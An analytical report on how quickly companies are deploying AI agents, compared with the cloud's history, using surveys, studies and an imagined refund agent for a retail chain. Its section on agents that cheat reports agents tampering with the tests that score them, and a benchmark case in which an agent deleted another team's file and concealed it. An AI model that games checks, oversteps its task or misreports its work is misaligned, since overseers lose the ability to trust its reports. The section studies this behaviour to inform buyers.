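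Forrester's *Predictions 2026* predicted that companies would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027, as finance chiefs became more involved and asked for proof of value. Rogelberg reports that spending on language models has instead doubled since late 2025. Finance chiefs may have slowed that growth, but there is no sign yet that budgets have stopped it. An overrun like Uber's is also evidence that staff took up the tools quickly.

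Companies find some of the money elsewhere. The investment firm Madrona (2026) reports that 45% have a separate AI budget, about 20% move money from hiring, and a similar share move it from other software. Hiring could be a far larger source. If the chain spends $2 million a year on customer service software and $20 million on clerks' wages, leaving 5% of the clerks' jobs unfilled frees $1 million, half of what it spends on that software.

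Moving money from wages to agents is also simpler in one respect than moving it from servers to the cloud, because wages and metered bills are both running costs. There is no half-paid-for equipment to delay the switch, although a long contract with an outside call centre could also delay it. But the company saves money only as clerks leave or it hires fewer of them, and until then it pays for both the clerks and the agent.

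### One purchase or many

Suppose the chain wants 20 agents and can install one every three months, so the rollout takes five years. If it first spends nine months buying a system that can run all 20, it finishes nine months later. At the end of the third year it has nine agents instead of twelve. The gap never exceeds three agents because the slow purchase delays the rollout only once.

Now suppose that each agent needs its own nine-month purchase. The result depends on how many purchases the chain can handle at once.

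| How the chain buys | Time until all 20 agents are in use |
|---|---|
| No purchase needed | 5 years |
| One purchase for all 20 | 5 years 9 months |
| Separate purchases, four at a time | 5 years 9 months |
| Separate purchases, two at a time | 8 years |
| Separate purchases, one at a time | 15 years 3 months |

Making four purchases at a time causes no more delay than making one big purchase, because the next agents are always ready before the engineers finish installing the last ones. With only two purchases at a time, the engineers have to wait for agents, so procurement limits how fast they can install them.

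Large companies can't be buying most of their agents separately. Those in IBM's survey each expected to add about 460 agents over the next year or so. If each agent took nine months to buy, a company would have about 345 purchases under way at any time (460 × 0.75). Most new agents presumably run on systems the company has already bought, or come with its existing software.

Separate purchases are more likely where each department wants a specialised agent from a different start-up, or where a public body's existing agreements don't cover the agent. In Levelpath's survey, 36% of organisations had shortened their AI contracts to avoid long commitments in a fast-changing market, so they will have to negotiate more often. Buyers may also have to start again after a trial. More than 60% of the buyers in Forrester's survey paid for some kind of trial, but only just over a third planned to move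 to the full version with the same provider.

Agents could do some of the purchasing work, such as comparing bids or checking contract terms. In Levelpath's survey, 20% of buyers said they would let an agent complete purchases under $10,000 with suitable controls, while 22% would let it only draw up a shortlist of suppliers. Agents could speed up small purchases considerably, but they would help less with large ones, where much of the delay comes from managers who haven't agreed on what they want and who will pay for it.

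## What slows agents that did not slow the cloud?

The main new friction is the work of checking an agent's decisions. An application that moves to the cloud should give the same answers as before, so a company can run both versions for a few weeks, compare the results and then stop checking. An agent decides new cases that have no earlier answer to compare against, so someone has to judge its decisions for as long as the company wants to be sure they are right. Uncertainty about who pays for mistakes and resistance from staff may also slow agents, but the evidence for both is weaker.

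### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose the refund agent needs 50 steps to sort out a complaint about an order that came in three parcels, one of them broken. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it gets all 50 right in about 61% of cases (0.99⁵⁰). *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at this reliability, a run of 69 steps is more likely than not to contain a mistake. To get all 50 steps right in 99% of cases, the agent would have to get each step right 99.98% of the time, or make one-fiftieth as many mistakes.

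Real agents don't follow this formula exactly, partly because their mistakes come in bunches. If the agent misreads the order number, many later steps will be wrong too. In handling 100 such complaints, the agent takes 5,000 steps and makes about 50 mistakes. Those mistakes would spoil about 39 of the complaints if they were independent, but only ten if they came in bunches of five. The formula can overstate how many tasks go wrong.

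Correcting mistakes also helps. If the refund agent fixes half of them before they do harm, it handles 78% of the 50-step complaints correctly instead of 61%. If it fixes nine in ten, it handles 95% correctly.

It is less clear how often agents correct their own errors. *ReflectPO* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on simulated tasks with many steps, and found that it later corrected only 19% of its wrong steps. The leading models are far more capable, so they probably do better. But *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a review of research on long tasks, found that models don't reliably improve their answers when they check their own work without outside evidence. In one comparison of three older models, the most accurate corrected 17% of its errors and the weakest corrected 27%, perhaps because the strong model's few errors were harder to spot.

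Agents also fail less often when they recover from errors quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* illustrates this with a model in which each step has a 3% chance of introducing an error, and each further step with an uncorrected error has a 5% chance of turning it into a failure. In this model, an agent that never notices its errors fails in about 57% of 50-step runs. If it has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and fixing the error, it fails in about 32%, and with a 50% chance, in about 12%.

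Besides better models, several things would reduce the problem. The payment system can refuse any refund larger than the order, which gives the agent the outside evidence it needs. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves regular copies of the agent's working state, so the agent can return to a point before the mistake and try again with what it has learned. This works only for things the agent's software controls. Rewinding can't recall an email, for example, though the shop could hold each payment for a day before sending it.

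Another method is to split the task into tiny steps and correct errors at each one, for instance by taking a majority vote among several attempts. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system using this method completed more than a million steps without a mistake. If three attempts at a step are each right 99% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the agent gets all 50 steps of the complaint right in 98.5% of cases. But the million-step task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which every move has a definite right answer. Three copies of the refund agent would all miss an exception that the clerks never wrote down, so voting would not correct the error.

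The friction arises when an agent makes few enough mistakes to be worth buying but the company can't yet tell.

### Do companies let agents act without approval?

Many companies still want a person to approve important changes, and they may have become more cautious during 2026. The technology news site VentureBeat polled its readers and panel members in June, July and August. It asked whether their organisations let agents put changes to code or systems into production after automated tests alone, without human review. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, gives these results for organisations that deploy autonomous agents:

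| Answer | July | August |
|---|---|---|
| Allow some unreviewed changes, or are building towards it within a year | 75% | 56% |
| The same, among final purchasing decision-makers only | 88% | 61% |
| Expect to keep human approval for the foreseeable future | 20% | 42% |

The 56% in August combines the 32% that already allowed unreviewed changes, for specific low-risk agents or changes, with the 24% that were still working towards doing so.

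Companies have good reason to doubt their tests. Among respondents in the August survey whose organisations test before release, 61% had seen at least one agent or AI feature pass and then fail in front of customers in the previous year. In June, half of organisations had seen this happen, and one in four had seen it more than once, according to *Enterprise AI is entering an evaluation gap*. The August figure excludes organisations that don't test, so it doesn't prove that failures became more common.

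Machine Learning Times reports that only one in twenty respondents fully trusted automated tests in June. According to VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, that share nearly tripled in July, while the failure rate stayed the same. Oddly, organisations that had been let down by a test were the most likely to remove people from the process. This may be because organisations with many agents have both more failures and more approvals to remove.

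The surveys are small, and each used a different group of self-selected respondents. August had 140 respondents, of whom about 118 worked for organisations with agents. Even a random sample of 118 would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points around the 56%. Final purchasing decision-makers made up 53% of August's respondents and 44% of July's, though the drop also appears within that group. More worryingly, use of OpenAI's testing tools apparently rose from 31% to 59% in one month. Companies rarely adopt tools that fast, so the two groups probably differed in more than job titles.

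June's survey of 157 people suggests that July's result was not a fluke. It put the share allowing or building towards unreviewed changes at 66%, apparently counting organisations without agents. If such organisations were as common as in August (16%), the share among organisations with agents would be about 79%, close to July's 75%. The surveys are therefore some evidence of a real fall in August and better evidence that a large minority of companies intend to keep human approval. They don't show why, and they cover software changes, so a company that insists on approving those might still let an agent pay small refunds alone.

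Other surveys also find that people check much of what agents do. Respondents to a survey by Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, said people verified 69% of agents' decisions. They expected to keep a person involved in about 60% of the work in business applications even in the long run.

### Why human approval limits the pace

Human approval slows every task, not just the first. Suppose a clerk at the national chain needs ten minutes to handle a refund and two minutes to approve one that the agent has prepared. With 10,000 refunds a month, the agent cuts the clerks' work from about 1,670 hours to 330. A faster agent would not reduce those 330 hours, and they would double if refunds doubled. If only refunds above $50 need approval, and those are a tenth of the total, the work falls to 33 hours.

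Programming offers the best measurements, because software records who wrote each change, who reviewed it and when. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of accepted code changes per engineer.

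Over ten months, the company's developers went from proposing 21 changes a month each to 44, and total volume rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as many changes to review. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three changes a month and handled the rest of the extra load by approving changes without comment.

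Quality did not obviously suffer. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, though He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and maintenance problems. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI budgets and was unusually keen on AI, so most companies would probably gain less. AI accounts for only part of the doubling. Comparing developers' output before and after they adopted AI, and adjusting for changes that affected everyone, gives a gain of about 1.5 times.

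So approval didn't keep this company from reaching its target, because the company no longer asked people to approve everything. In other studies, the later stages didn't keep up. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, saved 180% more code changes but published only 30% more releases, the finished versions that users can install.

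Demirer and colleagues explain the gap with a production model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for people's time. If code (*X*) and human effort (*H*) carry equal weight, the output of a stage is

*Y* = (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

and starts at 1 when both inputs are 1. Tripling the code while human effort stays the same raises output by only 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are chosen here for illustration, but output hits a limit whatever the weights are.

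The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of what they would ask agents to build. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) helps fill that gap with records from 718 firms. After firms adopted coding agents, their engineers wrote 30% more lines of code, but completed work did not rise significantly, and the data rule out a rise of more than 12%. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Three studies with different data therefore suggest that the bottleneck is human work after the coding stage, and two of them point to review in particular.

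Companies can relax the limit by checking fewer decisions once an agent has a good record. If the chain checks 3,000 refunds and finds no mistakes, it can be 95% confident that the agent gets fewer than about one in 1,000 wrong, provided the checks were careful and future cases are similar. At 10,000 refunds a month, that many checks take about nine days. After that, the clerks could check a random sample and every large payment. A company that signs 20 supplier contracts a year would need 150 years to collect the same evidence, so it will probably keep approving each one.

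The other option is to automate review. According to MIT Sloan, Demirer and colleagues conclude that AI's value depends on whether it also eases these later stages. But automated checks are safe only if the agent can't easily fool them.

### Agents that cheat

An agent that cheats makes a task look finished without doing it properly, for example by tampering with the test that scores its work. This is worse for a buyer than an ordinary mistake because the test may not catch it. AISI, the British government's AI security institute, points out that cheating can make tests overstate a model's abilities and can mislead users where success is hard to verify. The institute uses "cheating" without implying that the model means to deceive.

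The security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, with 20 models and 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent has to free up space in a file store shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

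| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The estimates are rough. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but chance can't explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates apply to scenarios Gray Swan wrote to study this behaviour, and an agent handling simple refunds may have fewer opportunities to cheat.

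Agents also cheat outside such tests. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents took steps clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of these, the agents both went beyond the task and used some form of deception. A list like this can't show how common the problem is.

Buyers can already avoid much of the risk by choosing a different model. They can also prevent the agent from editing the tests or the records that show whether it succeeded. A careful company would have to keep human approval for almost everything done by the models at the bottom of the table. The models at the top may soon cheat rarely enough that random checks suffice for routine work. Even a rate of 0.8% is too high, though, if a single case could be very expensive.

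### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

A company whose agent promises a customer the wrong refund will usually have to answer for the mistake, whereas a company whose cloud provider's data centre fails typically gets a credit on its bill. A Canadian tribunal decided a case about a similar mistake, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay about C$800.

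When an agent makes a mistake, the company using it may recover little of the loss from the supplier. Software contracts often cap the supplier's liability at roughly a year's fees. Suppose a company pays $24,000 a year for a refund agent, which wrongly approves 5,000 refunds averaging $40. With a cap of one year's fees, the company loses $200,000 and can recover at most $24,000. It can negotiate a higher cap, but that adds legal work before the purchase, and a small supplier may not have the money.

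Insurance might not cover agents' mistakes. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI from general liability policies. A company whose insurer adopts one must bear the risk itself or buy separate cover. Some specialists sell this cover, including the start-up Armilla, which has offered policies against AI errors since 2025, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. Cover will probably stay patchy for a few years, because insurers need a record of losses to set a sensible price, and they will get one only as companies use agents.

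Sector rules can also require a person to decide. Since January 2025, California has barred health insurers from relying on AI alone to deny care as medically unnecessary. A doctor or another qualified professional must make that decision, although an agent can still prepare the file. US lenders must tell applicants the specific reasons for refusing them credit, so they can't use an agent whose credit decisions they can't explain.

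The EU's AI Act applies to all sectors, but its duties depend on the use and start at different times:

- Since 2 February 2025 it has banned a short list of uses, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.
- Since 2 August 2025 companies that release new general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of their training data.
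- Since 2 August 2026 suppliers have had to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- For high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, companies must have a competent person oversee the system and must keep its logs for at least six months. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses like these.

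The Act requires little more of the refund agent than a line in each email disclosing that an AI system wrote it. But an agent that rejects job applicants needs an overseer, and EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect a person. The law is therefore likely to slow agents in hiring, lending and similar fields much more than in ordinary office work.

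There is little direct evidence that worries about responsibility have delayed agents so far. CIO Dive reports that an EY survey of 500 US business decision-makers found gaps in company policy and a "lack of regulation" among the main barriers to agents. Some managers seem to want clearer rules more than fewer rules. A few court decisions and a standard contract would remove much of this uncertainty, and a company that has settled its terms with one supplier can reuse them. For most private firms, uncertainty about responsibility looks like a one-off delay.

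### Staff resistance and new jobs

Cloud migration mainly threatened the jobs of the people who ran a company's servers. When a retail chain uses agents to handle refunds, they take over part of its clerks' work, but the chain still needs those clerks to explain the exceptions to its refund policy and check the agents' decisions. Clerks who expect to lose their jobs have little reason to share what they know, such as that one brand of kettle often arrives broken.

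Survey results differ on how much workforce resistance matters. More than 60% of the decision-makers in EY's survey agreed that fear of replacement would stifle the adoption of agents. But when The Information, a technology news site, surveyed 281 of its readers in August 2025, only 14% named workforce resistance as a primary barrier in their organisation, the lowest share for any barrier listed.

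The questions explain part of the difference. People readily agree with a statement about what fear will do, while The Information's readers had to say what was holding back their own organisation at the time. Those readers were also an unusual group. Half came from companies with less than $10 million in revenue, 43% worked in technology, media or communications, and 30% were chief executives or owners, who may hear about resistance after everyone else. Both surveys also have commercial interests behind them. EY sells advice on this kind of change, and The Information labelled its article as partner content and quoted an AWS executive throughout.

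The two results are compatible if resistance seldom stops a company from starting to use agents but slows its progress afterwards. The study by He and colleagues gives some evidence of this, based on what people did rather than what managers said. After the last model release in the study, in February 2026, only 36 developers were still working without AI, so open refusal was evidently rare. Yet developers' output rose by only about 12% when they started using the tools. Most of the gain came as they used them more, and light users gained nothing. Learning new ways of working took time even at a company with enthusiastic managers and, presumably, fairly willing staff. Customer service clerks have more reason to fear an agent than programmers have to fear a tool they control.

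Redesigning jobs is probably the slower part. According to Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning* (2026), 74% of leaders expect their companies to redesign or rebuild nearly half of their business processes around agents within four years. Companies' forecasts for the cloud were regularly too high, and this one may be too. In the refund department, someone has to decide which clerks will check the agent, who will take the difficult cases, and how to evaluate clerks who now handle only the complaints the agent couldn't. Each department has to work this out for itself, which limits how fast a company can adopt agents.

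Training will help, and 64% of the leaders in EY's survey expected to do more of it over the next year, up from 49% a year earlier. A promise not to dismiss anyone would probably do more than training to win the clerks' cooperation. The chain could keep this promise by leaving jobs unfilled when people quit, but before its most experienced clerks left, it would have to write down what they know.

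## How fast are companies deploying agents?

By mid-2026, about 40% of large companies had taken agents beyond the pilot stage in at least one part of the business. Far fewer had done so in any particular department, and small firms were well behind. Adoption rates quoted in 2026 ranged from 11% to 79%, mostly because they measured different things.

### Why the surveys disagree

The share of companies that have adopted agents depends on whether pilots and experiments count. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) presents McKinsey's survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries. Among respondents at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one function, 17% said it was piloting them and 16% said it was experimenting. The adoption rate is therefore 40% if only scaling counts, 57% if pilots are included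 and 73% if experiments are included too. For smaller organisations, the equivalent rates are 22%, 40% and 59%.

Adoption figures also depend on how a survey defines an agent. McKinsey counts systems that can plan and carry out several steps on their own, so a refund agent that needs a clerk to approve every payment still qualifies. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business applications at organisations with at least 250 employees. It found that 75% were piloting, deploying or already using some form of agent, but only 15% were even considering fully autonomous agents, which need no human oversight.

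In the same two months, Gartner ran a larger survey of 2,501 CIOs and other technology executives. *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* (Gartner, 2026) reports that only 17% of their organisations had deployed agents. Gartner calls this its 2026 survey, but the fieldwork took place before 2026 (Gartner, 2025). The 17% excludes pilots, which probably explains much of the gap between 17% and 75%.

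Some surveys leave out companies without agents. Deloitte polled 501 US leaders between April and June 2026, all at organisations that were at least piloting agents. CIO Dive reports that Deloitte found 15% of organisations had scaled multi-agent systems. That figure probably comes from the same survey, in which case the share among all organisations is lower.

Most of the sponsors sell advice on AI, which could bias their results in either direction. A high adoption rate may make clients afraid of falling behind, and a low success rate may persuade them to pay for help. PwC, for instance, follows its survey results by advising companies to "get off the bench" and recommending its own software for coordinating agents. Forrester reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents, but only "a small minority" had them in meaningful production beyond what Forrester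 calls "agentish" chatbots. Its summary gives neither the sample size nor the exact question.

### The origins of "79% adopt, 11% in production"

Basu (2026) writes in *The Agent Trap* that 79% of organisations report some adoption of agents but only 11% run them in production, and blames poor governance for the gap. In a footnote, Basu attributes both figures to PwC's 2025 survey, citing it through a website's collection of AI statistics. PwC's own account of the survey includes the 79% figure but not the 11%.

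PwC surveyed 308 US executives in the last week of April 2025. According to PwC Ireland, the survey asked them to choose the best description of how their company was adopting agents. PwC's *A potential pitfall with agentic AI?* (2025) reports that 17% chose full adoption and 27% chose limited adoption. Another 35% chose broad adoption, for a total of 79%. The options included "not currently using but exploring" but not piloting, so an executive whose company was running a single trial could reasonably have chosen limited adoption.

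PwC itself warns that reports of full adoption often reflect excitement about what agents could do. It says many employees were only using agent features in ordinary business software to update records or answer questions. Most respondents (68%) said that half or fewer of their colleagues dealt with agents in their daily work.

The 11% most likely comes from Deloitte's *Tech Trends 2026*, which EMARKETER's *Enterprise AI adoption lags as strategy gaps slow deployments* cites. In Deloitte's report, 38% of technology leaders said their organisations were piloting agents and 11% said they had them in production. KPMG has published two other figures of 11%. One is the share of large US companies that had deployed agents in early 2025. The other, in KPMG's *Global AI Pulse* (2026), is the share of companies that stand out for how they build AI into their operations.

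The 79% and the 11% come from surveys that asked different people different questions, so the 68-point difference between them is not the share of companies that have adopted agents without getting them into production. In Deloitte's survey, 49% of respondents were at least piloting agents, and about three-quarters of those (38 of 49) had none in production. These figures are a fairer basis for Basu's argument, and they still show a large gap between trying agents and relying on them.

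### What changed between 2025 and 2026

KPMG's figures come from two surveys. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (2026) covers US companies, and *Global leaders prioritize AI investment despite economic uncertainty* (2026) covers companies in 20 countries. The table lists them with the other main surveys.

| Survey | Date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
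|---|---|---|---|---|
| PwC | April 2025 | 308 US executives | Adopting agents to any extent | 79% |
| Gartner, application managers | May–June 2025 | 360 managers | Piloting, deploying or already using agents | 75% |
| Gartner, CIOs | May–June 2025 | 2,501 technology executives | Has deployed agents | 17% |
| Deloitte, in EMARKETER | *Tech Trends 2026* | Technology leaders | Agents in production | 11% |
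| KPMG, worldwide | Early 2026 | 2,110 senior executives | Deploying and scaling agents (32%) or coordinating several (27%) | 59% |
| KPMG, US | April–May 2026 | 204 leaders at companies with $1 billion or more in revenue | Deploying agents | 53% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues, large | May–June 2026 | 595 people at organisations with $1 billion or more in revenue | Scaling agents in at least one function | 40% |
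| Tinkoff and colleagues, smaller | May–June 2026 | 1,035 people at other organisations | The same | 22% |
| Forrester | 2026 | Enterprise leaders | Adopting agents | About 75% |

Changes within one survey are more informative than differences between surveys. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% in 2025 to 40% in 2026, while the share with no agents fell only from 30% to 27%. Most of the growth therefore seems to have come from companies that were already trying agents. Among smaller organisations, the share scaling agents stayed at about 22%.

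KPMG's US figures have risen faster and less smoothly. KPMG (2026) reports that 12% of companies were deploying agents in 2024. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reports 11% in early 2025 and 42% two quarters later. It is surprising that the share nearly quadrupled in six months, since a single AI purchase often takes four or five months. Some companies probably switched on agents in software they already had, or began calling their existing tools "agents".

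The series then reached 55% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second. With about 200 respondents, the margin of error is around 7 percentage points, so the two-point drop is well within it. *AI Agents Enterprise Adoption Hits 62%, KPMG Survey* (Blake, 2026) gives 62% for the third quarter. But that figure is second-hand and covers companies "deploying or developing" agents, and a company can develop an agent for months before using it. Even if the question had not changed, a nine-point rise could be chance with samples of this size.

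More companies are coordinating several agents across workflows, which may be a clearer sign of progress. The share of large US companies doing this doubled from 9% to 18% between the first and second quarters of 2026, though 18% is only about 37 of the 204 companies sampled.

### What official statistics add

Statistical offices survey ordinary firms as well as large ones, and they have no AI services to sell. They mostly ask about AI in general, but their results still put a rough upper limit on agent use, because any firm that uses an agent is using AI. The US Census Bureau found that only 18% of American firms used AI around the turn of 2026. A figure like 79% therefore can't describe American firms in general, unless many owners fail to recognise the agents in their software as AI.

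According to Eurostat, the share of EU firms with at least ten employees that use AI rose from 8% in 2023 to 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. That is an average of 6 percentage points a year, about twice the average pace for cloud use. AI use in 2025 was roughly as common as cloud use in 2014, eight years after Amazon began renting servers. The comparison isn't exact, because Eurostat also counts older kinds of AI, such as speech recognition, that some firms used long before ChatGPT.

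These official figures measure how many firms use AI, not how much they use it. US workers spent only about 5% of their work hours using AI in early 2026. The best records of actual use come from programming. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, for example, nearly every developer now uses AI. No comparable records exist for work on refunds or accounts.

### AI revenue and cloud revenue

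Revenue shows what customers pay for, so it avoids the problem of executives exaggerating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put its revenue at about $100 million for 2023, $1 billion for 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion for 2025. These figures are best read as annualised rates at the end of each year, meaning a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026.

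Amazon first published separate results for its cloud business in 2015, going back to 2013. The table uses those results and later filings.

| Annual revenue | AI companies | Amazon's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | Anthropic, around the end of 2024 | Before 2013 |
| $10 billion | Anthropic, around the end of 2025 | 2016, with $12.2 billion |
| $100 billion | OpenAI and Anthropic combined, by July 2026 | 2024, with $107.6 billion |

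Amazon's cloud business took about ten years after EC2 launched to pass $10 billion in revenue, and 18 years to pass $100 billion. Anthropic's revenue grew from about $1 billion to nearly $10 billion in one year, and Anthropic and OpenAI together reached $100 billion less than four years after ChatGPT was released.

The comparison somewhat favours AI because it counts two AI companies but only one cloud company. With Microsoft's and Google's cloud revenue included, the cloud would have reached $100 billion several years earlier. An annualised rate is also higher than a full year's revenue when sales are growing fast. But Anthropic's accounts confirm the growth is real. Its marketplace sales imply total revenue of about $16 billion in the first half of 2026, close to the $17.5 billion Amazon's cloud took in during all of 2017.

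Revenue still doesn't measure autonomous work. Much of it comes from chatbots, including subscriptions that people buy for private use. Suppliers also charge for effort rather than results, so if the refund agent tries a difficult case three times before it succeeds, the supplier may earn three times as much for one refund. Conversely, when the price of tokens halves, the same amount of work brings in half the revenue.

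Revenue can also grow quickly without many more companies using agents. A large company that gives every programmer a coding agent may spend more on AI than hundreds of small companies. This would explain how AI revenue could multiply in a year when McKinsey found no increase in scaling among smaller organisations.

### Programmers first, and large firms before small ones

Even in the departments that use agents most, deployment beyond pilots is uncommon. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reproduces McKinsey figures in which 12% of respondents said their organisation was scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. Manufacturing was lowest, at 3%. Service operations, the category closest to customer support, was below 10%.

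Among technology companies alone, software engineering leads, with 31% scaling agents for it. When McKinsey asked about "software coding agents" as a type of tool, about 20% of all respondents said their organisation was scaling them, twice the share who reported scaling agents in software engineering. Some respondents evidently don't think of a coding tool as an agent, or don't connect it with that department.

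Customer support looks stronger in PwC's survey, where 57% said their companies were using agents in customer service or planned to within six months, though this figure doesn't separate use from plans. Only 20% of executives trusted agents with financial transactions, compared with 38% for data analysis, so a refund agent may start by answering questions and get access to the payment system much later.

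Deployment varies widely by industry too. Deloitte found that 28% of companies in technology, media and telecommunications used agents at least moderately, and no industry had a higher share. KPMG polled 100 leaders at US asset managers and private equity firms in May 2026. Only 19% of these firms were deploying agents, while 52% were piloting them. They planned to spend an average of $103 million on AI over the next year, so lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason more of them weren't deploying agents.

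The gap between large and small firms is wider for AI than for the cloud. In Eurostat's 2025 figures, 55% of large firms used AI, compared with 17% of those with 10 to 49 employees. For cloud services, the shares were 85% of large firms and 52% of small and medium-sized ones. Small firms may catch up once common business software includes agents that need little setup, but McKinsey's figures show no sign that this had happened by mid-2026.

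### Which frictions are already visible?

One-off delays have not kept most large companies from trying agents. Security review and procurement may have delayed them by months, but an annual survey is too infrequent to show a delay that short. Such delays may also be why some of the 27% of large organisations without agents still had none, although a company could equally well have found no good use for one. Among the 18% of PwC's respondents whose companies did not use agents, the top reason was a lack of clear uses or business value.

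Data residency has not obviously slowed large companies' deployment either. If it were a serious obstacle outside the US, KPMG's worldwide figure would probably be well below its American one. In the first quarter of 2026, the worldwide figure was 59% and the American one was 55%, or 64% if the 55% excludes companies coordinating several agents. The difference is small either way, but a global average could hide long delays in a few countries. Location may have more effect on which supplier a company chooses. In Gartner's 2025 survey, half of the technology executives outside the US expected regional factors to change their dealings with suppliers.

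Many companies have started using agents, but few use them widely. The need to redesign jobs is a likely cause. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of the 2,002 technology executives Gartner surveyed from May to July 2026 had explicit plans to redesign roles for a workforce of people and agents. Staff resistance may also be growing. In KPMG's US survey, it rose from 5% to 20% in one quarter, though it was only 2% at technology companies. The samples are small, but the pattern fits the idea that resistance appears after the first deployments, once agents start to change people's work.

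However, a company may stop after a pilot because the project isn't worth continuing, not because of a friction. In the same Gartner survey, only 13% of executives said AI had brought significant or transformational value, and Gartner estimates that a given use has a one in five chance of succeeding. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any contribution to operating profit, about the same as a year earlier. Only 31% of the executives Gartner surveyed had rules for deciding when a pilot should not go into production, so many companies may be continuing weak projects, which would make the number of delayed agents look larger than it is.

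Unpredictable bills already limit use at some companies. About 20% of McKinsey's respondents said operating costs had constrained their organisation's use of AI, and about 10% said the same of agents in particular. The companies that gained most from AI were about three times as likely as others to report cost limits on coding agents, which is consistent with budgets becoming a problem only after staff have taken up the tools.

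The surveys include little about vendor lock-in, but 32% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one software product or feature because it could build its own with coding agents. A company that builds a tool in-house avoids a tender and a new supplier, but its own staff then have to maintain the tool.

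## How far can the cloud's history forecast the spread of agents?

The cloud's history is a better guide to how companies misjudge a new technology than to how fast agents will spread. It shows that managers can be too optimistic for years and that growth can stall far below the level they planned for. The cloud's pace is a weaker basis for forecasting agents, because companies can install agents without moving their old applications. Forecasters also disagree about whether slow companies or the agents' own limits are holding adoption back, and the cloud's history can't settle that question.

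### The argument that adoption always takes time

*The AI summer* (Evans, 2024) pointed out that only about a third of large companies' computing was in the cloud, 25 years after Salesforce began selling software that runs in a browser. Online shops took more than 20 years to reach 20% of US retail sales, and Apple sold only 5.4 million iPhones in the first 12 months. ChatGPT spread faster at first because people already had the devices and connections to use it, but most of those who tried it used it only once or twice, or every couple of weeks.

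In slides from November 2025, Evans described failed AI pilots as the usual trouble with new technology, and expected companies to spend another 20 years automating the obvious tasks. But he also noted that with PCs, the web and smartphones, people knew the physical limits on what next year's product could do, while nobody knows how much better language models will get. That uncertainty weakens any forecast based on earlier technologies.

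In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) reach a similar conclusion from a theory of how technology spreads. They divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, users learn to work with them, and organisations and laws adapt. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a better model speeds up only part of the process. They think this would hold even if AI systems improved themselves, because many of those limits lie outside the systems. Air traffic control, for example, still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, even though the drawbacks of the delay are obvious.

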